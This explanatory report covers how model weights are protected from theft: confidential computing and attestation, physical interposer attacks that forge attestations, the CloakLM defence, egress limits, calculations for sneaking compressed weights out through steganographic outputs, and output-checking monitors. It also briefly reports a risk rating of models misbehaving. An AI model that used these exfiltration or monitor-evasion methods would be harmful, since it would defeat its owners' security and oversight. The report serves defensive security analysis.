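The attacks that can copy a large model quickly need control of the host or physical access to it. Confidential computing aims to make control of the host much less useful by having the processor and GPU stop the host from reading the model's memory. CloakLM, a software defence by Jain and colleagues, instead leaves the weights readable but scatters them, so that a thief has trouble reassembling a copy.

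### How the weights reach a protected GPU

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the main processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never receives. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's GPU protection requires such a machine, because the GPU driver and inference engine run inside it.

The owner of the weights then needs a way to hand over the decryption key without trusting the host. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running, makes this possible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design for releasing the key, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the GPU's part. Together they give roughly this sequence:

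1. The host starts the confidential virtual machine, and the hardware records a fingerprint of the software in it.
2. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key for the traffic between them.
3. The GPU signs a report on its identity and firmware. The signing key derives from a secret that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. The virtual machine runs programs on the GPU only if the report passes a check.
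4. Ordinary programs on the host fetch the encrypted weights from storage and pass them into the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine sends its own attestation to the key service, along with a public key that it has just created.
6. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are acceptable, it encrypts the key to the weights with that public key, so that only this virtual machine can open it.
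7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and puts them in a shared part of host memory, called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them into its own memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a stricter design, in which the key service releases the key only to the GPU. The main processor passes on data it cannot read, so its software would never handle the unencrypted weights. NVIDIA's GPUs use the two-part arrangement described above.

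### Who can still read them

On a server set up this way, the host's root account, kernel and hypervisor no longer have access to the weights. A hypervisor's snapshot of the virtual machine would contain encrypted memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a GPU in confidential mode also disables JTAG (a hardware debugging connection) and its performance counters, and gives the server's baseboard management controller only basic health data. NVIDIA's separate developer mode turns the counters back on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a key service releases the decryption key to an environment in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt the weights outside the protected area too.

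The engine and everything else inside the virtual machine keep their access, including the engine's libraries, the virtual machine's kernel and root account, and the GPU driver. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too. The intruder at NEAR AI in November 2026 was in this position after exploiting SGLang. Confidential computing therefore does not protect against most of the engine flaws described earlier, but it does stop an intruder who has escaped from another container on the host.

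Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone starts an old version of the protected software with a known flaw. The fingerprint is genuine, so the key service releases the key, and the attacker uses the flaw to read the weights. To prevent this, the owner has to remove each flawed version from the key policy, so an engine with frequent security fixes needs frequent policy changes. An attacker who takes over the machine that builds the software could also insert malicious code before anyone records the fingerprint.

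If the key service belongs to the cloud company that runs the servers, that company could in principle bypass the policy and decrypt the weights, so the model's owner still has to trust the company that confidential computing should exclude. Running the key service inside its own protected environment avoids this. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND effectively requires this arrangement for models that need its two highest security levels. It is hard to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage for a key.

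These defences don't protect copies of the weights made before encryption for serving. Developers normally finish training outside any protected environment, so unencrypted copies exist there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying those copies or training under the same protection.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

NVIDIA brought confidential computing to GPUs in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU. This defeats the kind of PCIe recorder used in the Hermes attack. But when eight Hopper GPUs run one model together, data crosses NVLink, the fast connection between them, unencrypted. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink too.

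Models too large for eight GPUs need a bigger group of protected GPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole rack with Vera Rubin NVL72, at close to unencrypted speed. Jain and colleagues note that NVIDIA's protection does not encrypt traffic between racks, which still travels over ordinary networks. An operator can encrypt that traffic separately, but one unprotected machine in the group is enough to expose part of the model.

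Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted, but on Hopper it almost certainly is not. Gu and colleagues write that data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while it runs, and Chrapek and colleagues agree that the H100's HBM has no encryption. Instead, the GPU sets aside a protected region and blocks the processor and other GPUs from reading it.

Chrapek and colleagues say that NVIDIA added HBM encryption in Blackwell, while Jain and colleagues say that the weights are still in plaintext behind access controls. NVIDIA's white paper does not settle the matter. It mentions keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but it also describes data being decrypted on arrival in the GPU's protected memory, and presents NVLink encryption, not HBM encryption, as Blackwell's improvement for groups of GPUs. Jain and colleagues are probably right. Encrypting HBM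 is also becoming harder because the encryption circuits would have to keep up with its rising bandwidth, which VentureBeat lists as about 8 terabytes per second for each Blackwell GPU and about 22 for each Rubin GPU.

Plaintext in HBM is useful mainly to an attacker who can open the GPU's package and probe it. Gu and colleagues put such attacks outside the system's threat model (the attacks it is meant to withstand) and note that an attempt would probably destroy the chip.

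### The cost in speed

Jain and colleagues say most inference still runs without confidential computing because it causes a slowdown of roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Newer measurements are much lower. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether confidential computing was on.

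| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| A 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| One GPU, SGLang as shipped, with unfavourable settings | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each command took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of text generation, which needed about 181 commands, and protection made it take 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single unit, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent. The rest comes mostly from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which is why eight GPUs slow down more than four.

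Loading is also slower, because only one processor core at a time handles the encryption for each GPU, which limits transfers to the GPU to about 10 GB per second. The 30 GB model from the earlier examples would take three seconds to cross the link instead of half a second, which hardly matters for a server that runs for days.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have a commercial reason to report low figures. So does NVIDIA, whose own test on Blackwell also found minimal overhead. Still, Asad and Grunseid's comparison is well controlled, and they publish their bad results too. Such tests can easily go wrong. One of their early runs showed a slowdown of 16 per cent instead of the real 2 per cent, because previous programs had left the GPU in a faulty state. They did not measure start-up time, attestation or traffic between machines, so the slowdown is less certain for a model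 that spans several machines. For a model that fits on one machine, speed is no longer a good reason to do without the protection.

### Protection for users' data and for weights

Confidential computing can hide users' data from the company running the model, hide the weights from the company running the servers, or do both. Most documented uses serve the first purpose. NEAR AI, for example, uses it to protect users' privacy and runs open models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss both purposes, but the two example projects they cite protect users' data.

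Their paper also only describes a design, and does not state that Anthropic serves its own models this way. The hardware was available, since Chrapek and colleagues found in 2025 that Microsoft's and Google's clouds both offered H100s with confidential computing. But neither these services nor a published design shows that a leading developer uses confidential computing to protect its closed weights.

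### Physical attacks on the processor's memory

Three attacks published in 2025, WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, let someone who can open a server defeat the processor's half of the protection with cheap equipment. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. TEE.fail extends WireTap to newer memory and comes from the same team, while a separate team developed Battering RAM.

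| Attack | Memory | Cost of the equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel's SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and write access to memory protected by SGX; the attack also works on AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key that is valid for TDX; signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP |

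SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a virtual machine. The cost of WireTap comes from Keysight (2025), which gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the first two attacks. The cost of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where some of the attack's inventors work.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the attacks to one root cause, the way server processors encrypt memory. The encryption depends only on the key, the data and the address, so under one key the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the interposer only reads the signals. The attackers build a dictionary of encrypted values whose contents they know, and use it to recognise those values later. In Battering RAM, the interposer changes the signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which gives the attacker access to protected memory.

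The attack in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to model servers because it works on DDR5 memory, which current ones use. The team built its equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system. They extracted the key that certifies a fully updated Intel machine's attestations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post about the aftermath, gives the extraction time as about 15 minutes.

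A listening interposer is a poor tool for copying weights directly. It captures traffic on one memory channel out of 16 or more, and the dictionary works only for data with few possible values. The processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, so a block of 8-bit weights has up to 256¹⁶ possible contents, far too many to list. After start-up, the weights are mostly in HBM, which the interposer cannot read.

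### From a forged attestation to the weights

The stolen attestation key is more dangerous to weights than the tap. Chuang and colleagues used the key they extracted to sign statements that an unprotected machine was running protected software, and the normal checks accepted them. A thief could do the same in step 5 of the sequence above, and the key service would then send the weights' decryption key to a machine the thief controls completely. As with a stolen storage credential, the thief would need only a few bytes to obtain the whole model.

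GPU attestation did not prevent this kind of fraud. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running GPU programs without any protection. This worked because users rely on the processor's attestation to know that the GPU belongs to the protected machine, and the researchers had forged that attestation. They did not extract a key from a GPU or break its encryption.

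The researchers tested this on two applications, one of them a front end for a language model. They did not try to obtain a closed model's weights, which would also require the encrypted weight files and a connection to the key service. A dishonest server operator would have both, since its own programs normally carry the files and messages. An outsider who bought a server would have to get them some other way.

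A key service can also refuse unfamiliar machines. The attack works best against blockchain networks, which let anyone join from any location with a valid attestation. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or accepting only processors on a list of known ones. A developer that knows which servers it owns or rents can keep such a list fairly easily. The thief would then have to physically open one of those servers, which is much harder than buying one. After that, the stolen key would work from elsewhere until the developer removed that server's processor from the list.

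### What the manufacturers say

Intel and AMD do not plan to fix these flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same about SEV-SNP. Intel points to an integrity check on newer Xeon processors that gives some additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The check would not stop an attacker from eavesdropping on the memory bus, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change the encryption.

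An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption on every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic as of 2026.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's physical security and worries about hackers or other tenants, but much less reassuring for one who wants protection from the data centre's operator. KU Leuven says that attackers could reach a server's motherboard through maintenance staff or government surveillance, and that Battering RAM leaves no trace. The RAND report that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite requires protection against physical attacks at its top two levels, and these processors do not provide that protection by themselves.

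NVIDIA's white paper is hard to reconcile with the processor makers' answer. Published two months before TEE.fail, it lists preventing data leaks through interposers on PCIe and DDR memory as a goal, and excludes only "sophisticated" physical attacks. NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect DDR memory, but both companies exclude the TEE.fail attack, which a hobbyist can now carry out for under $1,000.

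An attacker can sometimes learn something from a confidential virtual machine without physical access. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, who inferred private data from TDX machines by watching how programs used shared parts of the processor. The attack needs a malicious host but no extra hardware. It detects memory access patterns that depend on secret data, and Intel says careful programming inside the virtual machine can prevent it. An engine reads a dense model's weights in much the same order whatever their values, so this attack probably threatens keys and users' text more than weights.

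The GPU's half has had much less public testing. Gu and colleagues describe most of the relevant parts as closed, including firmware that nobody outside NVIDIA can inspect. They therefore had to reconstruct the design from patents, intercepted traffic and open-source drivers, and they reported the security problems they found to NVIDIA. Because so little information is public, the lack of a published attack that reads a confidential GPU's memory is only moderate evidence that such an attack is impossible.

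### CloakLM

CloakLM needs no special hardware. Jain and colleagues implemented it by adding about 300 lines of code to vLLM and PyTorch, the software library that vLLM uses to manage GPU memory. Programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations, so CloakLM can scatter the weights across physical memory in 2 MB blocks, called pages, while their virtual addresses stay in order.

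The software loads the model's layers in random order, moves the pages to random physical locations, and fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying memory across it. It can also move the pages again while the model runs.

On an unprotected server, 91 per cent of the address ranges in an 8-billion-weight Llama model and 96 per cent of those in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model were physically contiguous. CloakLM reduced both figures to about 2 per cent. In the reconstruction test described earlier, Jain and colleagues rebuilt up to 11 GB of an unprotected model in about eight hours, but with CloakLM they could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time.

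The difference is easy to explain. A model of 64 MB fills 32 pages, and the number of ways to order 32 pages is

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵,

so trying them one after another is hopeless. Without CloakLM, neighbouring pages stay together in a few long segments, which leaves far fewer orders to try.

However, this is a weak attack. A more capable thief could look for statistical similarities between pages, or test small groups of pages instead of the whole model. Many thieves would not need to guess, because a full dump of GPU memory includes the page tables. Jain and colleagues nevertheless exclude attackers who can read these tables from their threat model, and they did not use the tables in their own reconstruction.

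The PCIe test is also limited because it used the same software-generated traffic and small image classifier as the unprotected version. Shuffling the classifier's layers reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing between its two possible answers. A large language model has many layers of identical size, which might make sorting them harder, but nobody has tested this.

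CloakLM adds little overhead. Moving the pages takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and doing so once every thousand passes through the model had no noticeable effect on speed. The extra PCIe traffic lengthens loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, or 35 seconds for the largest model tested. With CloakLM, copying 48 GB of GPU memory took more than eight minutes instead of 45 seconds. The delay gives an operator more time to notice the theft, but it would do little to stop an attacker who can wait.

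Jain and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation, which is that CloakLM trusts the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers, so anyone who controls those can undo it. They describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and say that CloakLM succeeds if rebuilding a model takes more effort than training an equivalent one. Eight hours of failed guessing does not show that it meets this standard, because training a large model costs tens of millions of dollars. CloakLM also has no effect on tools that read memory through the engine's own addresses, such as SGLang's R-Fork command, because these receive the weights in the right order.

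### What each defence removes from the list of readers

The table returns to the positions from which someone can read the weights on an ordinary server.

| Position | Confidential computing | CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the engine's own process | Can still read the weights | Can still read the weights |
| Root | Shut out on the host, but not inside the virtual machine | Can still read the weights |
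| Operating-system kernel and GPU driver | The host's kernel is shut out; the kernel and driver inside the virtual machine are not | Can still read the weights |
| Hypervisor | Shut out, apart from side channels and undiscovered flaws | Can still read the weights |
| Devices with DMA, including other GPUs | Shut out of protected memory; on Hopper, traffic between GPUs is still readable | Can copy the bytes but has to reorder them |
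| People with physical access | Shut out of the PCIe link; can attack main memory with an interposer; HBM probing is out of scope | Can copy the bytes but have to reorder them |

Confidential computing is a much stronger defence than CloakLM because it blocks access by administrators and the hypervisor, the easiest routes to the weights. CloakLM is most useful where the hardware lacks confidential computing, or as a small extra obstacle to someone who manages to probe HBM. An operator can use both, but a thief who gets in through a bug in the engine bypasses both. The only barrier left is any limit the operator has set on data leaving the server.

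## Calculations of how weights could be moved out, and experts' ratings of the risk

A thief who can read a model's weights still has to get them out of the data centre. An employee might carry them out on a disk. A remote attacker has to send them over a network, where the owner can limit the speed and watch the traffic.

### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a group of machines. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so the shortest time in which a thief could send it out is 8 trillion bits divided by the permitted rate.

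| Permitted rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

None of these limits would stop a thief from sending out a credential.

Text needs very little bandwidth. The GPU in the earlier example produces at most about 3,570 tokens a second for a batch of 32 users. At roughly four characters per token, that is 14 kilobytes, or 114 kilobits, a second. Formatting and encryption add to the traffic, but an operator could still limit this GPU to a rate in the lower half of the table without delaying any users. At 114 kilobits a second, moving out a terabyte of weights would take more than two years. Moving out the 30 GB model on this GPU would take only 24 days, so such a limit protects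 large models much better than small ones.

The operator has to enforce the limit on separate equipment that an intruder with root on the host can't reach. The limit also has to cover the combined traffic of all the machines. If a thousand servers each send a different part of the model at 1 megabit a second, the full terabyte is copied out in 2.2 hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before any human can react.

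In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. It considered them more experimental than its other new security measures, most of which were standard practice elsewhere. To set the limits, its staff had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also helped them detect intrusions. Anthropic expects to lower the permitted rates until even an attacker who has broken deep into its systems would struggle to send the weights out unnoticed. It may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

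Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 claims more modestly that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI had a similar rule by July 2025, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel (2025), which cited the Financial Times. None of these accounts gives a permitted rate, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table applies.

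A server that answers customers has to send those answers out, so its operator can't block all outgoing data. Even if the operator blocks every other route, a thief can try to hide the weights in the answers.

### The arithmetic of a slow theft

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, calculate how long that would take. Their attacker already controls the server and can read unencrypted weights, but can send data only in the model's answers to accounts that the attacker has created or taken over. The data has to be hidden in ordinary-looking text or images, a practice called steganography, because the operator inspects outgoing traffic. The theft takes *T* days:

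*T* = (*M* × *c*) ÷ (*E* × *N* × *s*)

*M* is the size of the model in bits, *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The remaining term, *c*, accounts for compression and must be the fraction of the original size that remains, which is 1/16 for 16-fold compression. Brown and colleagues define it as the "multiplicative reduction in model size" and write elsewhere of "16×" compression, but entering 16 would make the theft 16 times slower instead of faster. Their own estimates use a fraction, 1/32.

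If the operator has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft on any day, the thief's chance of finishing first is

(1 − *p*)^*T*.

The example model is roughly GPT-4 as Brown and colleagues imagine it, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. They allow the attacker 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 per cent of an assumed 100 million daily users. They set *s* at 10 per cent and *p* at 0.1 per cent. A user who receives ten pages of text a day receives 240,000 bits, so an uncompressed theft takes

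28,800,000,000,000 ÷ (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 6,000 days.

The same calculation for the paper's other kinds of service gives these results:

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Chance of success | Compressed to 1/32 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| The same plus one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
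| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | Over 99.9% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

Compression makes the biggest difference to a text service, where it changes theft of the weights from hopeless to likely. The kind of output matters even more, because adding a single image a day multiplies the traffic by 51, while compression shrinks the model by a factor of only 32. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images and speech, so that the language model's servers send out only text.

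The chances of success are much less reliable than the times, because *p*, the operator's daily chance of detection, is a guess. If it were 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the compressed theft from a text service would succeed 15 per cent of the time instead of 83 per cent. The formula also keeps *p* the same however fast the thief sends data, a limitation that Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Its result that a video service would probably fail to notice 200,000 accounts taking its model in seven minutes is therefore unreliable. The calculation also leaves out the computing power that the thief would need to compress a huge model on the victim's machines without attracting attention.

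### How small a stolen model can be

Engineers often compress models to 8 or 4 bits per weight to make them cheaper to run. They rarely go much further, because the compressed model has to work well immediately. A thief can compress the model more aggressively and repair the damage with extra training after the theft.

Brown and colleagues tried this on two openly published models from Alibaba. Their method replaces small groups of weights with references to a short list of typical groups, then does the same with the remaining errors. They tested the repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

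| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (uncompressed) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (uncompressed) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 48.5 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points, while AQLM, a leading method for ordinary compression, left it no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues describe this as 16-fold compression, although 16 ÷ 1.15 is closer to 14. The repair used a billion tokens of training text, about 0.01 per cent of the original amount. A model with random weights scored only 25.6 after the same training, so the repair did not simply teach the model everything again.

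The result for Qwen2-7B is much less impressive. At 1.52 bits it scored 48.5, which beats AQLM's 34.0 but is 22 points below the uncompressed model and loses about half of that model's lead over guessing. It also scored below the uncompressed Qwen2-1.5B. A thief who could choose between the two would do better to take Qwen2-1.5B at 2.03 bits, which scores 55.5 and takes up less than a third of the space.

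The repair of Qwen2-7B used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, and more training might have recovered much of the loss. The result therefore does not show that larger models compress badly.

Brown and colleagues suggest, by extrapolation, that a thief might compress Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. They base this on the average difference between the original and compressed weights, which stayed very small. They did not run the compressed model on any language test, so nobody knows whether it would still work. The upper end of the "16× to 100×" range in the paper's abstract has no better support. Even compressing a model to 1/32 of its size, as the theft calculation assumes, means storing half a bit per weight, slightly less than the 0.58 bits at which Qwen2-1.5B lost 8 points.

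All these ratios assume that the weights start at 16 bits each. If an engine already serves its model at 4 bits per weight, compressing it to 1.15 bits shrinks the stolen file only about 3.5-fold. Still, a copy of a leading model damaged by compression could be better than anything the thief can download legally. An operator choosing an egress limit should probably assume that a thief needs to send only about a tenth as much data as the 16-bit model contains.

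### Changing the weights to hinder or trace a thief

Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of altering the weights themselves. The first, extra training to make the weights harder to compress, increased their compressed size by only 3 to 10 per cent.

Another idea, which they credit to Buck Shlegeris, is to keep changing the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same. In a language model's attention layers, which relate different parts of the text to each other, two tables of weights, *W_Q* and *W_K*, affect the result only through the product *W_Q*ᵀ*W_K*. The owner can pick any invertible matrix *O* and replace *W_K* with *OW_K* and *W_Q* with (*O*⁻¹)ᵀ*W_Q*. The product is then

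*W_Q*ᵀ*O*⁻¹*OW_K* = *W_Q*ᵀ*W_K*,

exactly as before. If the owner changes *O* regularly, pieces of the weights that a thief steals on different days no longer fit together.

However, the thief can calculate the product, which never changes, and use a standard decomposition to put every piece into a common form. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer of a small model and made it usable again with a few dozen training steps. Recovering all the layers at once proved much harder, so the defence may still make the thief's work harder. The defence would not affect a thief who copies the whole model at once, hides the copy on the server's disk and sends it out slowly.

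Brown and colleagues prefer a forensic watermark, which helps the owner trace a theft but does not prevent it. The owner encodes a 128-bit message, such as the time and the server that held the copy, in tiny changes to many weights in a layer. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on an A100 GPU. After they trained the marked model further on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message.

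They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark, and they report no test of whether it survives their own compression. The owner also needs a copy of the stolen weights to read the mark, so the mark could identify the source of a file posted online but would not help against a government that runs the model in secret.

### Checking the model's answers

An operator can also check the model's answers for hidden data. Simple filters search for long strings of numbers, or for text to which another language model assigns a low probability. Rinberg and colleagues consider both filters easy to evade, since a careful attacker can hide data in text that reads naturally.

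Their own method checks a model's answers against a second server. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the engine picks one using a random number derived from a starting value called a seed. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should make nearly the same choices. If an answer contains tokens that the second server would have been very unlikely to pick, someone may have altered it to carry data.

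The match is imperfect because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. An honest server therefore produces a few unexpected tokens, and a thief can still hide a little data among them. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data could be hidden this way on four openly published models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5 per cent of the capacity remained usable, which slows the theft more than 200-fold. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would take over 200 days instead of one.

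They give the traffic in that example as "1000Gb" a day, which would normally mean gigabits, but the one-day figure fits only if they mean gigabytes. Their abstract puts the rate of false alarms below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, while the introduction gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower and a big difference for a service with millions of answers to check.

The 200-fold slowdown applies to a thief who could otherwise use all of the outgoing traffic. If steganography can use only a tenth of it, as Brown and colleagues assume, the check slows the thief about 20-fold, and the compressed theft from a text service would take about ten years instead of 188 days. But compression weakens the defence. If the thief in the 1 TB example could shrink the model 14-fold, the theft would take about two weeks instead of 200 days.

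Checking takes fairly little compute, because a GPU can process a finished answer all at once, typically 3 to 10 times as fast as it could write one. But the checking server needs its own copy of the weights, which gives the operator another machine to protect. The operator must keep the attacker from reaching that server, and still has to close every outgoing route other than the answers.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

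These calculations assume the attacker is already inside. Experts have to judge how likely an attacker is to get that far, and most people in the field use a framework that RAND published in 2024. It lists 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. Some go through the serving layer, such as running unauthorised code or exploiting the model's interface, but many others do not, including bribery, burglary and tampering with equipment before delivery. The list is good evidence of how many routes exist, but it does not show how often attackers succeed with any of them.

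RAND also defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Rinberg and colleagues summarise them as follows:

| Level | Attackers a system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or pick targets opportunistically |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
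| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

For serving systems, RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored machines, hardening every interface through which people or programs use the model, and using confidential computing while the model runs. For the top security level, it also calls for physical limits on bandwidth and for isolated networks. Rinberg and colleagues intend their output checks mainly for a developer moving from level 3 to level 4.

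### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not confirm the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (The Free Press Journal, 2026). She said improving would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the companies' research.

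Neither company's published reply disputes the rating. The Greek newspaper Proto Thema reports that Anthropic called for more investment in defense against state-backed attackers and said that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter for government and industry together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. The Israeli news site ynet reports that an Anthropic spokesperson also said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work.

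It is unclear who made the assessments, when, and how closely they examined the serving systems. An anonymous rating would be fairly weak evidence on its own, but Anthropic's own documents broadly support it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises an appendix in which Anthropic says it designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments with new attack methods. Anthropic adds that no leading developer can yet stop such attackers.

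The August report does not rate the risk of weight theft separately. Its best-known change concerns a different risk, that the models themselves misbehave in high-stakes situations, which it raised from "very low" to "low", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders covers more people than the term suggests, because Anthropic's February report defines them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. That would include an engineer with root on a model server, even one with no special skill at espionage. Anthropic requires anyone who needs access to the weights to get a second person's approval, but it does not claim that this would stop such insiders.

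*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company falls short of its own standard, which promises protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop competing models. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including approval procedures and audit logs. Outsiders cannot check how well these controls work, and the public version of the August report leaves out caveats on six of the ten main controls that protect the weights.

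Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. New computing capacity comes from suppliers with uneven security, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies can strengthen their defences. The incentive to steal weights also grows as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or imitate its models through the normal interface. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that the company still leaves attacks by governments out of scope even though the theft of its strongest unreleased model would be "extremely bad".

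### Known leaks of weights

The best-known leaks of model weights did not require a government's hacking skills. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images, said intruders had broken into its code repositories on GitHub and elsewhere. The weights of its image models soon circulated on file-sharing networks. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a download link on the forum 4chan.

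In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed, watermarked version of one of the company's older models. An employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

In each case the weights were available as files, so nobody had to read them from a running server's memory. The Llama and Mistral leaks began with organisations that had received the weights legitimately, so an egress limit on the developer's own servers would not have prevented them. The leaker at Mistral's customer passed on a marked copy, which is the kind of leak forensic watermarks are meant for.

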